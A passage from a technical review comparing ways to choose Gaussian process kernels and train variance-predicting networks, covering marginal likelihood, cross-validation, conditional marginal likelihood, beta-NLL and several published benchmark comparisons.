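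Cross-validation did not always keep its advantage when Bachoc also estimated the length-scales. On a ten-input test function, with a squared exponential kernel and a separate length-scale for each input, maximum likelihood had a lower mean squared error than cross-validation (0.86 against 1.21), and its error bars were off by a factor of about 1.5 rather than 2.2. Cross-validation chose the length-scales by squared error alone in this comparison.

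Cross-validation also did worse than maximum likelihood when the training points lay on a regular grid. Bachoc attributes this to leaving out a grid point, which tests predictions only at grid points. With the wrong correlation function, the resulting scale does not carry over to places between them. Daily temperatures also form a regular grid, and a scale that suits filling gaps in them may not suit a forecast of tomorrow.

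For the Brownian motion kernel discussed earlier, Naslidnyk and colleagues worked out how smooth the true function can be for the error bars to keep shrinking in step with the errors as data accumulate. On their smoothness scale, a Brownian path, which is jagged everywhere, has a value of 1/2, and a function with a well-behaved first derivative has a value above 1. The limit is 1 with maximum likelihood and 3/2 with cross-validation. Leaving the first and last points out of the cross-validation average raises its limit to 2, because predictions at those points are harder and otherwise dominate the average.

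Above its limit, each method's error bars become too wide. At a smoothness of 3/2, the squared error divided by the maximum likelihood variance falls in proportion to $1/n$. With 100 times as much data, the error bars are therefore ten times wider relative to the errors, which adds about 2.3 nats to the log score of each forecast.

This theorem covers evenly spaced points, on which Bachoc found cross-validation to be worse, but the two results are compatible. Naslidnyk and colleagues require only that the ratio of error to width neither grows without limit nor shrinks to zero, so error bars that are always twice too wide would meet this condition. Bachoc measured the size of the ratio. He also used a sparse grid in five dimensions, whose 71 points occupy only 17 distinct positions when projected onto the first two inputs.

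### Training networks on the Gaussian likelihood

Many neural networks output both a mean and a variance for every input, and training minimises the average Gaussian log score on the training data. The widths can then change the point forecasts themselves. For one training point with outcome $y$, predicted mean $\mu$ and predicted variance $\sigma^2$, the slope of the loss with respect to the mean is

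$$\frac{\mu - y}{\sigma^2}$$

Under squared error, the slope is proportional to $\mu - y$, whereas training on the likelihood also weights each point by $1/\sigma^2$. This is sensible if some observations really are noisier than others, because they should then have less influence on the network. It is harmful if the variance is large only because the network has not yet learned that part of the function.

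In an early and clear account of the harmful case, Seitzer and colleagues trained a network on a sine wave of amplitude 0.4 with noise of standard deviation 0.01. The network first learned roughly a straight line and set its variances to match the errors. As it began to fit one part of the curve, the variance there shrank. If the error is 0.01 in that part and still 0.3 elsewhere, the well-fitted points have 900 times the weight of the others. The network kept refining the part it had already learned rather than fitting the rest. After ten million updates it still had not fitted the whole curve, whereas a network trained on squared error did so in 100,000.

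The true mean minimises both losses, so the poor fit comes from training, not the log score. Seitzer and colleagues propose a remedy called β-NLL, which multiplies each point's loss by $\sigma^{2\beta}$ and treats that factor as a constant when computing gradients. Setting β to 0 gives the ordinary likelihood, and setting it to 1 gives the mean the same gradients as squared error. They recommend 0.5 as a starting point.

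Across 12 standard regression datasets, training on squared error was statistically tied for the best RMSE on all 12, and training on the ordinary likelihood on only 5. On a dataset of buildings' energy use, the RMSE was 2.25 with the ordinary likelihood, 1.12 with β at 0.5 and 0.92 with squared error. *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks* (2022) describes the same "rich-get-richer" dynamic and proposes testing whether a network that also predicts variances has a squared error no worse than the same network trained to predict only the mean.

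Later work disagrees about the cause. Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression*, trace the problem to the objective. A flexible enough network can memorise training points and lower the loss without limit by shrinking the variances there. At the other extreme, the network predicts a flat mean and treats all variation as noise. They show that penalising the complexity of only the mean or only the variance does not rule out such solutions. Networks switched abruptly between the two extremes as the penalties changed, and repeated runs with the same settings could differ a lot.

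Jordahn and colleagues mostly did not see the training failure that Seitzer and colleagues described. When they used the accuracy of the mean on held-out data to decide when to stop training, all the methods reached a similar MAE. They suspect that other researchers stopped training when the validation log score was best, before the mean had finished improving. The variance starts to collapse towards zero once a network fits its training points closely, which worsens the validation log score while the point forecasts are still improving.

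The collapse was severe in their own experiments. On U₀, the network that learned the mean and variance together had a test log score of 28.5, which fell to −2.93 after they rescaled its variances by a single constant. That fall of 31.4 nats corresponds to error bars about eight times too narrow. The uncorrected variances were often still larger where the errors were larger, so one constant was enough to make them useful. This network would have ranked far behind the constant-width network before rescaling and slightly ahead of it afterwards.

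Two other studies from 2026 suggest that changing the loss helps with unstable training but not necessarily with overconfidence. *A Tale of Two Variances* (2026) measured how regularly the variance of its results shrank. On the Kin8nm dataset, the regular pattern explained 16% of the variation with the ordinary likelihood, 58% with the best of ten restarts, and 95% with β-NLL. *Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) trained networks to infer a model's parameters from simulated data. β-NLL improved the test log score by about 0.9 nats, less than a tenth of the gap to a method that changes how the network learns its variances. The forecasts remained overconfident because the network still learned its variances from errors on data that the mean had already fitted, and those errors are too small.

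Likelihood training can also improve point forecasts. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025) reports that the ordinary Gaussian likelihood outperformed squared error on a physics problem. Cataldo (2026), in *Halo*, added a second output for the width to three existing networks that forecast electricity prices. Mean squared error and MAE improved in 28 of 30 comparisons across five markets, and the average MAE fell by 1.7% to 11.0%, depending on the network. Both exceptions involved the same network in the German market.

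Cataldo suggests that electricity prices have volatile and calm periods, so the variance reflects real differences in noise. Giving less weight to the volatile periods would then be sensible. The explanation is plausible but untested, since every figure comes from a single training run. The Gaussian versions also used β-NLL with β at 0.5, so they do not show that the ordinary likelihood would have done as well.

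## When the marginal likelihood prefers the kernel that forecasts worse

Even when the error bars are well scaled, a kernel that forecasts worse can have the lower NLML, because the NLML includes predictions from before the model had learned much from the data.

The NLML measures how probable the whole 120-day temperature record is under a kernel, while a forecaster wants to know how well the fitted model will predict day 121. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, argue that the marginal likelihood suits tests of hypotheses fixed in advance, but is only loosely related to how well a trained model predicts. Their example of such a test is the early twentieth-century puzzle of Mercury's orbit. General relativity was compatible with few orbits other than the one astronomers saw, so it made that orbit more probable than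 rival explanations did. Nobody had to fit general relativity to the orbit first, but a forecaster has to fit a kernel to data before it is useful.

### A constant kernel

The simplest example is a kernel that gives every pair of inputs the same covariance, $k(x,x') = \tau^2$. Every function it allows is a flat line, and the height of the line has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation $\tau$, which I will call the prior width. Suppose the noise variance is 1 and the analyst has $n$ observations with mean $\bar y$. The forecast for a new observation is

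$$\frac{n\tau^2}{1+n\tau^2}\,\bar y$$

and the model's NLML is lower than that of a model with the line fixed at zero by

$$\frac{n\bar y^2}{2}\cdot\frac{n\tau^2}{1+n\tau^2} - \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1+n\tau^2)$$

With 20 observations and a sample mean of 0.5, this gives:

| Model | Forecast | Standard deviation of forecast | NLML relative to the zero model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Line fixed at zero | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
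| Prior width 1 | 0.48 | 1.02 | −0.86 |
| Prior width 100 | 0.50 | 1.02 | +3.60 |

The last two models make almost the same forecast with the same error bars, but their NLMLs differ by 4.5 nats. If the true height of the line is 0.5, both have an expected absolute error of 0.80 on new data, compared with 0.90 for the zero model. An analyst who compared only the zero model with the width-100 model would find a Bayes factor of 37 in favor of the zero model, even though its expected MAE is 12% higher.

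Nearly all of the gap comes from the first observation, which accounts for 4.2 of the 4.5 nats if its value is 0.5. The width-100 model predicts that observation with a standard deviation of 100, so it gives any particular value a very low density. On the twentieth observation, the two models' scores differ by about 0.001 nats. Widening the prior from 100 to 1,000 would add another 2.3 nats to the gap and leave the forecast practically unchanged.

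This sensitivity to the prior is reasonable if we want to judge the prior. Someone who said in advance that the height was probably between −2 and 2 made a bolder prediction than someone who allowed anything from −200 to 200, and deserves credit for being right, but that credit is for a prediction made with no data.

Lotfi and colleagues ran a similar example and found that increases in the prior variance beyond 10 barely changed the forecast but sharply lowered the marginal likelihood. They also constructed a model with a prior mean of 2 and a prior variance of 0.07 that fitted the data poorly but had a higher marginal likelihood than one that fitted well.

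Most analysts would fit $\tau$ instead of fixing it at 100. The NLML is lowest here at a width of 0.45, which gives a forecast of 0.40 and beats the zero model by 1.2 nats. Fitting solves the problem when the only doubtful part of the prior is a number the analyst can adjust, but it doesn't help when another part is wrong.

### Longer length-scales and smoother functions

Lotfi and colleagues drew 100 datasets from a Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel and a length-scale of 4. For each dataset, they took the first $n$ points, up to 150, and found the length-scale with the lowest NLML. On average, this length-scale was too long, especially with fewer than 20 points, and the bias disappeared as $n$ grew.

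They explain the bias by supposing that the analyst could choose any covariance matrix. The matrix with the lowest NLML would then allow only multiples of the observed record, so it would be useless for predicting anything else. A long length-scale moves the matrix in that direction by making all the values strongly correlated. Because an overlong length-scale fits the training points worse, this kind of overfitting looks like underfitting.

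In a more extreme case, Lotfi and colleagues generated data using a rational quadratic kernel with $\alpha = 0.05$, a length-scale of 0.5 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, then varied $\alpha$ in the model while keeping the length-scale correct. With the correct noise level, the marginal likelihood and the test likelihood changed with $\alpha$ in roughly the same way. When they assumed a noise standard deviation of 0.2, the marginal likelihood was highest near $\alpha = 0$ and fell sharply as $\alpha$ increased, while the test likelihood was lowest near zero and rose with $\alpha$.

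At $\alpha = 0.001$, the kernel gives function values at inputs one unit apart a correlation of 0.99, so the function is almost a flat line. At $\alpha = 0.3$, the correlation is 0.54. The nearly flat model predicted better when it had at most 15 observations, and the more flexible one predicted better from 50 onwards. The early predictions dominated the sum that makes up the log marginal likelihood, so the nearly flat model had the better marginal likelihood on the 50 training points.

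A third experiment shows how long this can last. Lotfi and colleagues generated 100 noisy points from a sum of sine and cosine waves with nine frequencies, and fitted one model with nine frequencies and another with three. The weights on the waves had independent Gaussian priors with variance 1, so each model is a Gaussian process with the kernel

$$k(x,x') = \sum_{d=1}^{D} \cos\big(d(x-x')\big)$$

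where $D$ is 9 or 3. The nine-frequency model followed the true function much more closely, while the three-frequency model was too simple. But the NLML was −53.8 for the simple model and −28.9 for the better one, a gap of 24.9 nats in the wrong direction. The nine-frequency model made better predictions after about 50 observations, but took 297 observations to make up for its poor start.

A better prior solved the problem. The true weights were smaller at higher frequencies, with a standard deviation of $1/d^2$. When Lotfi and colleagues gave the nine-frequency model a prior with the same standard deviations, it predicted well with both small and large datasets, and its NLML was about as good as the simple model's.

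These experiments are only indirect evidence about MAE. Lotfi and colleagues judged the kernels by test likelihood and by plots of the fitted curves, and a kernel with a worse test likelihood can have an equal or better MAE. The three-frequency model missed the shape of the true function, so its MAE was probably worse too. The rational quadratic result could be due more to the error bars than to the point predictions.

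### A neural network as the mean function

The NLML can also favor models that are too flexible. A Gaussian process may have a mean function $m(x)$ other than zero, in which case the data-fit term becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\mathbf{y}-\mathbf{m})^\top K_y^{-1}(\mathbf{y}-\mathbf{m})$$

where $\mathbf{m}$ lists the mean function's values at the training inputs. The log-determinant does not contain $\mathbf{m}$, so there is no penalty for a complicated mean function. If it passes through every training point, the data-fit term is zero and the variances can shrink towards zero, which lowers the NLML without limit.

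Lotfi and colleagues generated 100 evenly spaced points from a Gaussian process and trained on the first 50. A model with a constant mean gave reasonable forecasts for the other 50, with error bars that seemed well calibrated. They then replaced the constant with a neural network that had two hidden layers of 50 units (about 2,700 weights) and trained it by minimising the NLML. The new model's forecasts for the other 50 points were wrong and very confident.

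### Leaving out the early predictions

Lotfi and colleagues propose dropping the early terms from the chain rule, which writes the NLML as a sum of one-step predictions. The conditional marginal likelihood keeps only the terms from observation $m$ onwards:

$$-\sum_{i=m}^{n}\log p(y_i \mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}) = \text{NLML}(y_1,\dots,y_n) - \text{NLML}(y_1,\dots,y_{m-1})$$

In the constant-kernel example, suppose the first ten observations also average 0.5. On the last ten, the models with prior widths 1 and 100 beat the zero model by 0.92 and 0.90 nats. The gap between them shrinks from 4.5 nats to about 0.02, and the width-100 model now ranks ahead of the zero model, consistent with its better forecasts.

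For a Gaussian process, this calculation is exact and needs only the NLML of two datasets. Unlike the full NLML, the result depends on the order of the data, so Lotfi and colleagues average it over several random orderings when the data have no natural order. When $m = n$ and the average includes every ordering, it equals the leave-one-out log score.

The conditional version followed the test likelihood much better in the rational quadratic case with the wrong noise level, and it correctly ranked the nine-frequency model ahead of the three-frequency one. It did not remove the bias towards long length-scales, because choosing a hyperparameter to minimise the conditional version can also cause overfitting.

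Lotfi and colleagues also trained deep kernels with the conditional NLML and measured their point accuracy. They used 100 to 700 training points from standard regression datasets and conditioned on 90% of them. With small training sets, the conditional version gave a lower test RMSE than the full NLML, and the gap closed as the training sets grew. They also predicted the angle of a person's head from photographs of people who were not in the training data. With a squared exponential kernel on top of the network, the mean squared error was 0.066 ± 0.08 for the conditional version and 0.12 ± 0.04 for the full NLML. Those uncertainties make the head-angle comparison weak evidence, so the results on the standard datasets matter more.

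### Criticism and a reply

*On Bayesian Model Selection*, a post on the ICLR blog track, gives the most detailed criticism. It argues that the conditional marginal likelihood is close to cross-validation, but that cross-validation is usually better for forecasting. The conditional marginal likelihood drops the early terms of the sum but still includes predictions made with less data than the forecaster will have, so it can favor a model that learns quickly at first but ends up worse. It is more relevant for a model that keeps learning as new data arrive.

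The post tests this with a linear regression on 64 features in which all three candidate priors were wrong to different degrees. The NLML did not identify the best model. The conditional version, which held back half of the data for scoring, did so only after about 400 of the 500 observations. The post concludes that none of the scores it considers is reliable in every setting.

It also identifies a mistake in an experiment on image-classifying neural networks. Lotfi and colleagues had reported that the marginal likelihood was negatively correlated with test accuracy when the networks had broad priors, and that the conditional marginal likelihood was positively correlated with it. But their code had computed an ordinary validation loss, which scores each held-out point separately, instead of the conditional marginal likelihood, which scores the points jointly.

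In an example from Lotfi and colleagues, a model gives equal weight to two parameter settings. One setting gives two held-out points probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, and the other gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Each point has an average probability of 0.5, so scoring the points separately gives $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. Scoring them jointly gives only $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$, the probability of the pair under either setting.

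Lotfi and colleagues replied that the mistake affected one panel of one figure and that the corrected results were qualitatively the same. They pointed out that most of their other experiments, including those with Gaussian processes and deep kernels, used exact calculations. They said they had proposed the conditional version as a small change to the marginal likelihood that improves its agreement with predictive performance, not as a replacement for cross-validation. The ICLR Blogposts critique counters that, even after the correction, a validation loss averaged over parameter settings tracked test accuracy better than the conditional marginal likelihood did.

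This dispute mostly concerns approximations that neural networks need and Gaussian processes don't. For an ordinary Gaussian process with a few hyperparameters, the leave-one-out log score takes little computation, so the conditional marginal likelihood adds little when the order of the data doesn't matter. It is more useful for a temperature record, because an analyst can condition on the first 90 days and score one-day forecasts for the last 30, whereas leave-one-out would mostly test how well the model fills gaps.

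### The case for the marginal likelihood

The strongest argument for the marginal likelihood is that it automatically penalises needless flexibility. A University of Edinburgh teaching note compares models built from narrow and broad bumps. The narrow-bump model can fit both smooth and rapidly oscillating data, so it can explain unusual datasets, but it usually has a lower marginal likelihood than the simpler broad-bump model on well-behaved ones. Lotfi and colleagues make the same point with a straight line and a polynomial with 100 terms. Both can fit points on a line perfectly, but the polynomial spreads its probability over many more possible datasets, so it gives this one a much lower probability.

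Ordinary maximum likelihood has no such penalty. If the data lie near a low-dimensional surface, it always selects the largest number of dimensions available, while the marginal likelihood finds the right number given enough data. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the marginal likelihood as often better than cross-validation for learning kernels. The marginal likelihood also uses every observation for both fitting and scoring, so no part of a small dataset has to be held out.

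*A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) cites a 2016 result that links the marginal likelihood to performance on new data through PAC-Bayes bounds. These bounds limit a model's expected error on new data using its training error and the distance between its prior and posterior. Under certain conditions, a better marginal likelihood implies a better bound. The review says the debate is far from over and that the marginal likelihood's good practical record justifies more research.

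Lotfi and colleagues reply that the guarantee applies only to a model chosen before seeing the data. Comparing $k$ models adds $\log k$ nats to the complexity term in the bound, and a search over continuous hyperparameters has no finite $k$, so the guarantee no longer holds. This objection seems less serious for kernels with few parameters than for those with many. An analyst could fix a grid of ten values for each of three hyperparameters in advance, giving 1,000 models and adding 6.9 nats. The same grid for a deep kernel with 5,000 weights would add about 11,500 nats.

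The prior also matters less as data accumulate. In the constant-kernel example, the gap between prior widths 1 and 100 stays at about 4.5 nats, but the evidence against the zero model grows by about 0.125 nats per observation. If the sample mean stays at 0.5, the width-100 model overtakes the zero model at 53 observations. Lotfi and colleagues found the marginal likelihood reliable for the wave models with fewer than 50 points, when the prior still mattered for prediction, and again with more than 296.

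When every candidate kernel is wrong, the marginal likelihood generally ends up favoring the one with the best expected log score as the data grow, even if another kernel has a lower MAE. Choi, Spencer and Miller (2026), in *Robust model selection using likelihood as data*, add that this happens even if a much simpler model is almost as good, and that the result can be very unstable when two models are nearly tied. When they fitted mixtures of bell curves to the velocities of 4,215 galaxies, the Bayesian analysis favored more and more curves as they used more of the data.

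They propose treating the models' log scores on each observation as data and estimating the average difference and its uncertainty. In the opening table, kernel B leads by 0.064 nats per day. Suppose the daily differences are independent with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats. The average then has a standard error of 0.046, so the lead is only 1.4 standard errors from zero, although the Bayes factor is about 2,200. The Bayes factor is more decisive because it assumes that one of the two kernels is true.

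### Predictively oriented posteriors

A different approach is to keep the imperfect kernel and change how the model learns from the data. Lau, Knoblauch and Sharrock (2026), in *Predictively Oriented Gaussian Process Posteriors*, start from the fact that the usual posterior is the distribution $Q$ over functions that minimises

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{f\sim Q}\big[\log p(y_i \mid f)\big] + \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\Pi)$$

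Here $\Pi$ is the prior and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which keeps $Q$ close to it. The formula scores each function separately and then averages the scores. Lau and colleagues average the predictions first and then score the result:

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \mathbb{E}_{f\sim Q}\big[p(y_i \mid f)\big] + \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\Pi)$$

The order matters when no single function describes the data. Suppose that, at some input, outcomes are Gaussian around +2 half the time and around −2 the other half, with a noise standard deviation of 1. With plenty of data, the usual posterior concentrates on the best single function value, 0. Its expected log score there is 3.42 (lower is better), or 2.22 if the analyst also widens the noise to match the errors. A posterior that puts half its weight on +2 and half on −2 scores 2.05. The predictive mean is 0 in all three cases, so forecasting the mean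 gives the same MAE.

The new posterior has no simple formula, so Lau and colleagues approximate it with a set of candidate functions. Their algorithm repeatedly assigns observations to the functions that fit them best, then updates each function by ordinary Gaussian process regression on its share of the data. In their main comparisons with ordinary Gaussian processes, they used the kernel hyperparameters they had fitted for the ordinary model by marginal likelihood. The method therefore doesn't solve the problem of choosing a kernel, but it can reduce the harm from choosing a wrong one.

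Lau and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with blocks of outliers, uneven noise or two branches. In each case, it had a better held-out log score than an ordinary Gaussian process. When the ordinary model was correct, the two methods' scores converged as the amount of data increased.

They then predicted traffic flow on the San Jose freeway network from a subset of its sensors. With 200 training sensors, the log score was 1.13 for the ordinary model and 1.00 for the new model. With 275, the scores were 1.11 and 0.89, so the new model improved much more with the extra data. The two models' predictive means were almost identical, and the new model's better scores came from error bars that varied from road to road.

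Across 16 standard regression datasets, the new method usually improved the log score. It gained 0.42 nats on a protein dataset with 45,730 points and made no difference on two small datasets where the ordinary model was already reasonable. Part of the gain may come from how the noise variance was set. Lau and colleagues tuned it on held-out data for the new method, because tuning on the training data would drive it to zero, but set it by marginal likelihood for the ordinary model. Rescaling the ordinary model's error bars on the same held-out data would show how much of the improvement depends on the new posterior.

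## What published comparisons found

Lotfi and colleagues mostly used simulated data to show that the marginal likelihood can favor a worse forecaster. Comparisons on standard datasets and test functions give a better idea of how often the rankings differ in ordinary use. Mohammed and Cawley, in *Over-Fitting in Model Selection with Gaussian Process Regression*, compared seven kernels on eleven datasets. Petit, Bect and colleagues (2021), in *Parameter selection in Gaussian process interpolation*, compared eight degrees of smoothness on 48 problems. Both studies scored point forecasts by squared error, so their results are only indirect evidence about MAE. Two other studies, one by Rios and Tobar and one by Jordahn and colleagues, reported MAE but compared warped models and neural networks, not kernels.

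### Seven kernels on eleven datasets

Mohammed and Cawley took their datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection that machine learning researchers often use for testing. The training sets had between 90 and 1,792 points and between 2 and 99 inputs, with about a tenth of each dataset held back for testing. The researchers fitted the hyperparameters by minimising the NLML and repeated each experiment 100 times. They then ranked the kernels on each dataset from 1 (best) to 7, once by training NLML and once by squared error on the test data. The average ranks were:

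| Kernel | Training NLML | Test squared error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Squared exponential, separate length-scales | 1.41 | 3.00 |
| Rational quadratic | 3.09 | 3.77 |
| Matérn 2 | 3.18 | 3.41 |
| Matérn 3 | 3.82 | 3.68 |
| Squared exponential, single length-scale | 4.86 | 4.23 |
| Matérn 1 | 5.09 | 4.00 |
| Polynomial | 6.55 | 5.91 |

The squared exponential kernel appears in two versions. One uses the same length-scale for every input, and the other has a separate length-scale for each, so a very long length-scale can remove the influence of an irrelevant input. The three Matérn kernels are probably numbered from roughest to smoothest.

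Only three of the 21 pairs of kernels change order between NLML and squared error. The rational quadratic kernel ranks above two of the Matérn kernels on NLML but below them on squared error, and the third pair is the single-length-scale squared exponential and Matérn 1. The kernel with separate length-scales has the best average rank on both scores.

The gaps are much smaller on squared error. With seven kernels and eleven datasets, a gap in average rank must be about 2.7 to be significant under the usual test. On squared error, only the kernel with separate length-scales and the polynomial are that far apart. On NLML, the kernel with separate length-scales is also significantly ahead of Matérn 1 and the single-length-scale squared exponential. Mohammed and Cawley contradict themselves about the squared exponential comparison, but its gap of 3.45 ranks is large enough to be significant.

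### Does this show overfitting?

The kernel with separate length-scales has a much lower NLML than the others but is not clearly the best on test data, so Mohammed and Cawley conclude that it overfits the NLML.

The lower NLML is weak evidence for this, because the flexible kernel becomes the simple one when all its length-scales are equal, so its lowest NLML can never be higher. Even if the extra length-scales were useless, fitting them would lower the NLML by about half a nat each, or 49 nats for the 98 extra length-scales on the crime dataset, which has 99 inputs. The Schwarz criterion would add a penalty of 367 nats for the same length-scales. Whether the extra length-scales are justified therefore depends on how much they lowered the NLML, which average ranks do not show.

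The squared errors suggest that overfitting was not the general pattern. If the extra length-scales mostly fitted noise, the simple kernel should forecast better, but its average rank is 4.23, against 3.00 for the flexible kernel. Mohammed and Cawley note that the flexible kernel did not always have the lower error, and overfitting may well explain some of those cases. The flexible kernel had only nine training points per hyperparameter on the smallest dataset.

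Better error bars could also produce this pattern. Separate length-scales change which test inputs count as far from the training data, and therefore where the error bars widen. Better error bars improve the NLML but don't affect squared error. A held-out log score on the same splits would help to separate the two explanations, since the flexible kernel should score better if its error bars had improved and worse if it had overfitted.

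Another, simpler explanation is that small differences are easier to detect with the NLML. Suppose one kernel's one-step prediction errors are 1% smaller throughout. On the concrete dataset, with 927 training points, its NLML would be about 9 nats lower, a probability ratio of about 10,000. Its test squared error would be only 2% lower, on 103 test points. The NLML would then favor the better kernel almost every time, while squared error could rank either kernel first. This probably explains much of the pattern, since the two columns rank the kernels in nearly the same order.

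Mohammed and Cawley think this kind of overfitting is less of a problem in regression than in classification, and that it matters mostly for small datasets. The five middle-ranked kernels have average squared-error ranks between 3.4 and 4.2, so ranking them by MAE could easily give a different order.

### Forty-eight interpolation problems

Petit and colleagues studied data without noise, which is usual when a Gaussian process approximates a slow computer simulation, because the simulation always gives the same output for the same input. They used four outputs of a simulated electronic filter and twelve problems built from mathematical test functions, each with 10, 20 and 50 training points per input variable. They averaged the results for most problems over 100 training sets or functions, and tested each model on about 10,000 points.

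Petit and colleagues compared Matérn kernels that had separate length-scales and differed only in the smoothness $\nu$, which they fixed at one of eight values or let the fitting criterion choose. The criteria were the NLML, leave-one-out versions of squared error, the log score and the CRPS, and generalised cross-validation, a variant of leave-one-out squared error that gives isolated points less weight. They also tried kernel alignment, which is faster to compute, but its forecasts were so poor that they left it out of the main analysis.

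They scored the forecasts by squared error, the CRPS and the interval score. For a 95% interval, the interval score is the width of the interval plus 40 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. Here are some of the results for one output of the filter, with 60 training points and outputs scaled to have a variance of 1:

| Smoothness $\nu$ | Squared error ($\times 10^{-5}$), fitted by NLML | Squared error ($\times 10^{-5}$), fitted by leave-one-out squared error | Interval score, fitted by NLML | Outcomes inside 95% intervals, fitted by NLML |
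| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 | 2,560 | 2,780 | 1.05 | 99.3% |
| 3/2 | 7.41 | 8.95 | 0.0425 | 99.2% |
| 5/2 | 1.66 | 2.30 | 0.0191 | 96.5% |
| 7/2 | 1.95 | 3.14 | 0.0208 | 92.7% |
| ∞ (squared exponential) | 4.87 | 7.47 | 0.0416 | 76.3% |
| Chosen by the criterion | 1.69 | 3.37 | 0.0195 | 96.3% |

The choice of kernel affected the error far more than the choice of criterion. Raising the smoothness $\nu$ from 1/2 to 5/2 reduced the RMSE from 0.16 to 0.004, which divided the squared error by about 1,500. Changing the criterion changed the squared error by a factor of about two at most. Elsewhere, on the problems where the scores varied a lot, the smoothness typically explained over 80% of the variation in the logarithm of the squared error, and the criterion explained almost none.

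The last row is the most relevant to the choice between NLML and a point error. Choosing the smoothness by NLML, along with the other hyperparameters, gave a squared error of 1.69, almost as low as with the best fixed smoothness. Petit and colleagues also tried a mixed method, which fitted each kernel by NLML and then chose the smoothness by leave-one-out squared error. This gave a squared error of 2.00. On this problem, even someone who cared only about squared error would have done slightly better by comparing kernels on NLML.

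Over all 48 problems, fitting by NLML ranked first on all three scores, ahead of fitting by leave-one-out squared error even when the score was squared error. The criteria ranked in nearly the same order on each score, with generalised cross-validation last.

Minimising leave-one-out squared error on the training data gives a worse squared error later, probably because the criterion ignores the predicted variances and so uses only part of the information in the data. This does little harm if every candidate model is badly wrong, but it loses useful information when one of them is nearly right.

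Bachoc's results suggested that cross-validation is more robust than the NLML when the kernel is wrong. Petit and colleagues found this when the kernel was much too rough, but the benefit was small compared with the loss from using that kernel at all. When the kernel was too smooth, the NLML was more robust.

These results are much more favorable to the NLML than those of Lotfi and colleagues. One reason is that Petit and colleagues always had at least ten training points per input and fitted their few hyperparameters to the data. Several of Lotfi and colleagues' examples used fixed priors that kept affecting the NLML long after they stopped mattering for the forecasts.

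### Where squared error and error bars disagree

The rows for $\nu = 3/2$ and the squared exponential show how ranking by squared error could mislead. The squared exponential has a 19% lower RMSE, which corresponds to 0.21 nats on the log score. But only 76% of the outcomes fell inside its 95% intervals, compared with 99% for the rougher $\nu = 3/2$ kernel.

If the errors are Gaussian and each kernel's error bars are off by the same factor everywhere, the squared exponential's error bars are about 1.7 times too narrow and the rougher kernel's are about 1.35 times too wide. This worsens their log scores by 0.37 and 0.08 nats, respectively. The rougher kernel would have the better log score by about 0.08 nats, despite its worse point forecasts. The squared exponential has a slightly better interval score, at 0.0416 against 0.0425.

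Petit and colleagues found that a kernel that is too rough increases squared error much more than one that is too smooth. They prefer to select the smoothness by minimizing NLML over a list that includes at least 1/2, 3/2, 5/2, 7/2 and ∞. If it must be fixed in advance, they recommend 5/2 or 7/2, but warn that overestimating it tends to make the intervals too narrow.

The differences between kernels would be smaller with noisy data. With a noise variance of 0.1, the RMSE against new observations would be 0.35 for the rough kernel ($\nu = 1/2$) and 0.32 for the smoother one ($\nu = 5/2$), even if the errors in estimating the underlying function stayed the same. That is a gap of 12% instead of a factor of 39. Gaps for daily temperatures would probably be closer to those in Mohammed and Cawley's study.

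MAE would almost certainly give the same ranking where the differences in the table are largest. The rough kernel could have the lower MAE only if its forecasts were nearly perfect at almost all of the 10,000 test points and very bad at a few. For neighbouring values such as 5/2 and 7/2, either could have the lower MAE.

### Agreement between two halves of the data

Leave-one-out and the marginal likelihood are not the only ways to choose a kernel. Fischer, Gorbach and colleagues (2016), in *Model Selection for Gaussian Process Regression by Approximation Set Coding*, compared both with a criterion that comes from an analogy with sending messages over an unreliable channel. The analyst splits the training data at random into two parts, $D_1$ and $D_2$, and computes a posterior distribution from each. The score is the overlap between the two:

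$$\eta = \int p(\mathbf{f}\mid D_1)\,p(\mathbf{f}\mid D_2)\,p(\mathbf{f})\,d\mathbf{f}$$

Here $\mathbf{f}$ is a list of the function's values at a few inputs (two in the experiments), and $p(\mathbf{f})$ is the prior. The score is high if both parts of the data lead to similar and precise conclusions about the function. Fischer and colleagues averaged the score over 256 random splits and tried two versions of it that compute the posteriors differently.

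They measured test error by the mean standardised log loss, which scores the whole predictive distribution, so their results are not directly comparable with MAE or squared error.

On simulated data, the marginal likelihood fitted the hyperparameters of a known kernel slightly better than leave-one-out, and the new criterion did worse than both. Picking the right kernel was easier. Fischer and colleagues generated data from each of four kernels (squared exponential, rational quadratic, periodic and exponential, which is the Matérn kernel with $\nu = 1/2$) and fitted all four. Every criterion usually identified the correct one, though the squared exponential and rational quadratic were often tied.

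The criteria disagreed on real data. The first dataset was Earth's average land temperature for each day of the year, with 64 days for training and 301 for testing:

| Criterion | Kernel it ranked first |
| --- | --- |
| Marginal likelihood | Exponential |
| Leave-one-out | Rational quadratic |
| Approximation set coding, both versions | Squared exponential |
| Test log loss | Exponential, then rational quadratic |

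The exponential kernel was selected by marginal likelihood and also had the best test score. Fischer and colleagues doubted this choice because the kernel's curve looked like straight lines drawn between the training points. They preferred the squared exponential as a compromise, despite its unfavorable test score. Their argument seems weak, because a curve can look implausible between points and still come with the best predictive distribution. But the test days lay between training days, so the result is better evidence about filling gaps than about forecasting.

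The marginal likelihood did less well on the second dataset, the hourly output of a power plant. It selected the periodic kernel and approximation set coding selected the squared exponential, but the exponential kernel again had the best test score. A periodic kernel can make sense for inputs such as air temperature and pressure, because if its period is longer than the range of the data, it never repeats and behaves much like an ordinary smooth kernel.

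The marginal likelihood succeeded on one of the two datasets and failed on the other, in a comparison of only four kernels. Still, the results show that a criterion can reliably find the right kernel in simulations, where one of the candidates generated the data, but be much less reliable on real data, where none did.

### Kernel search with a language model

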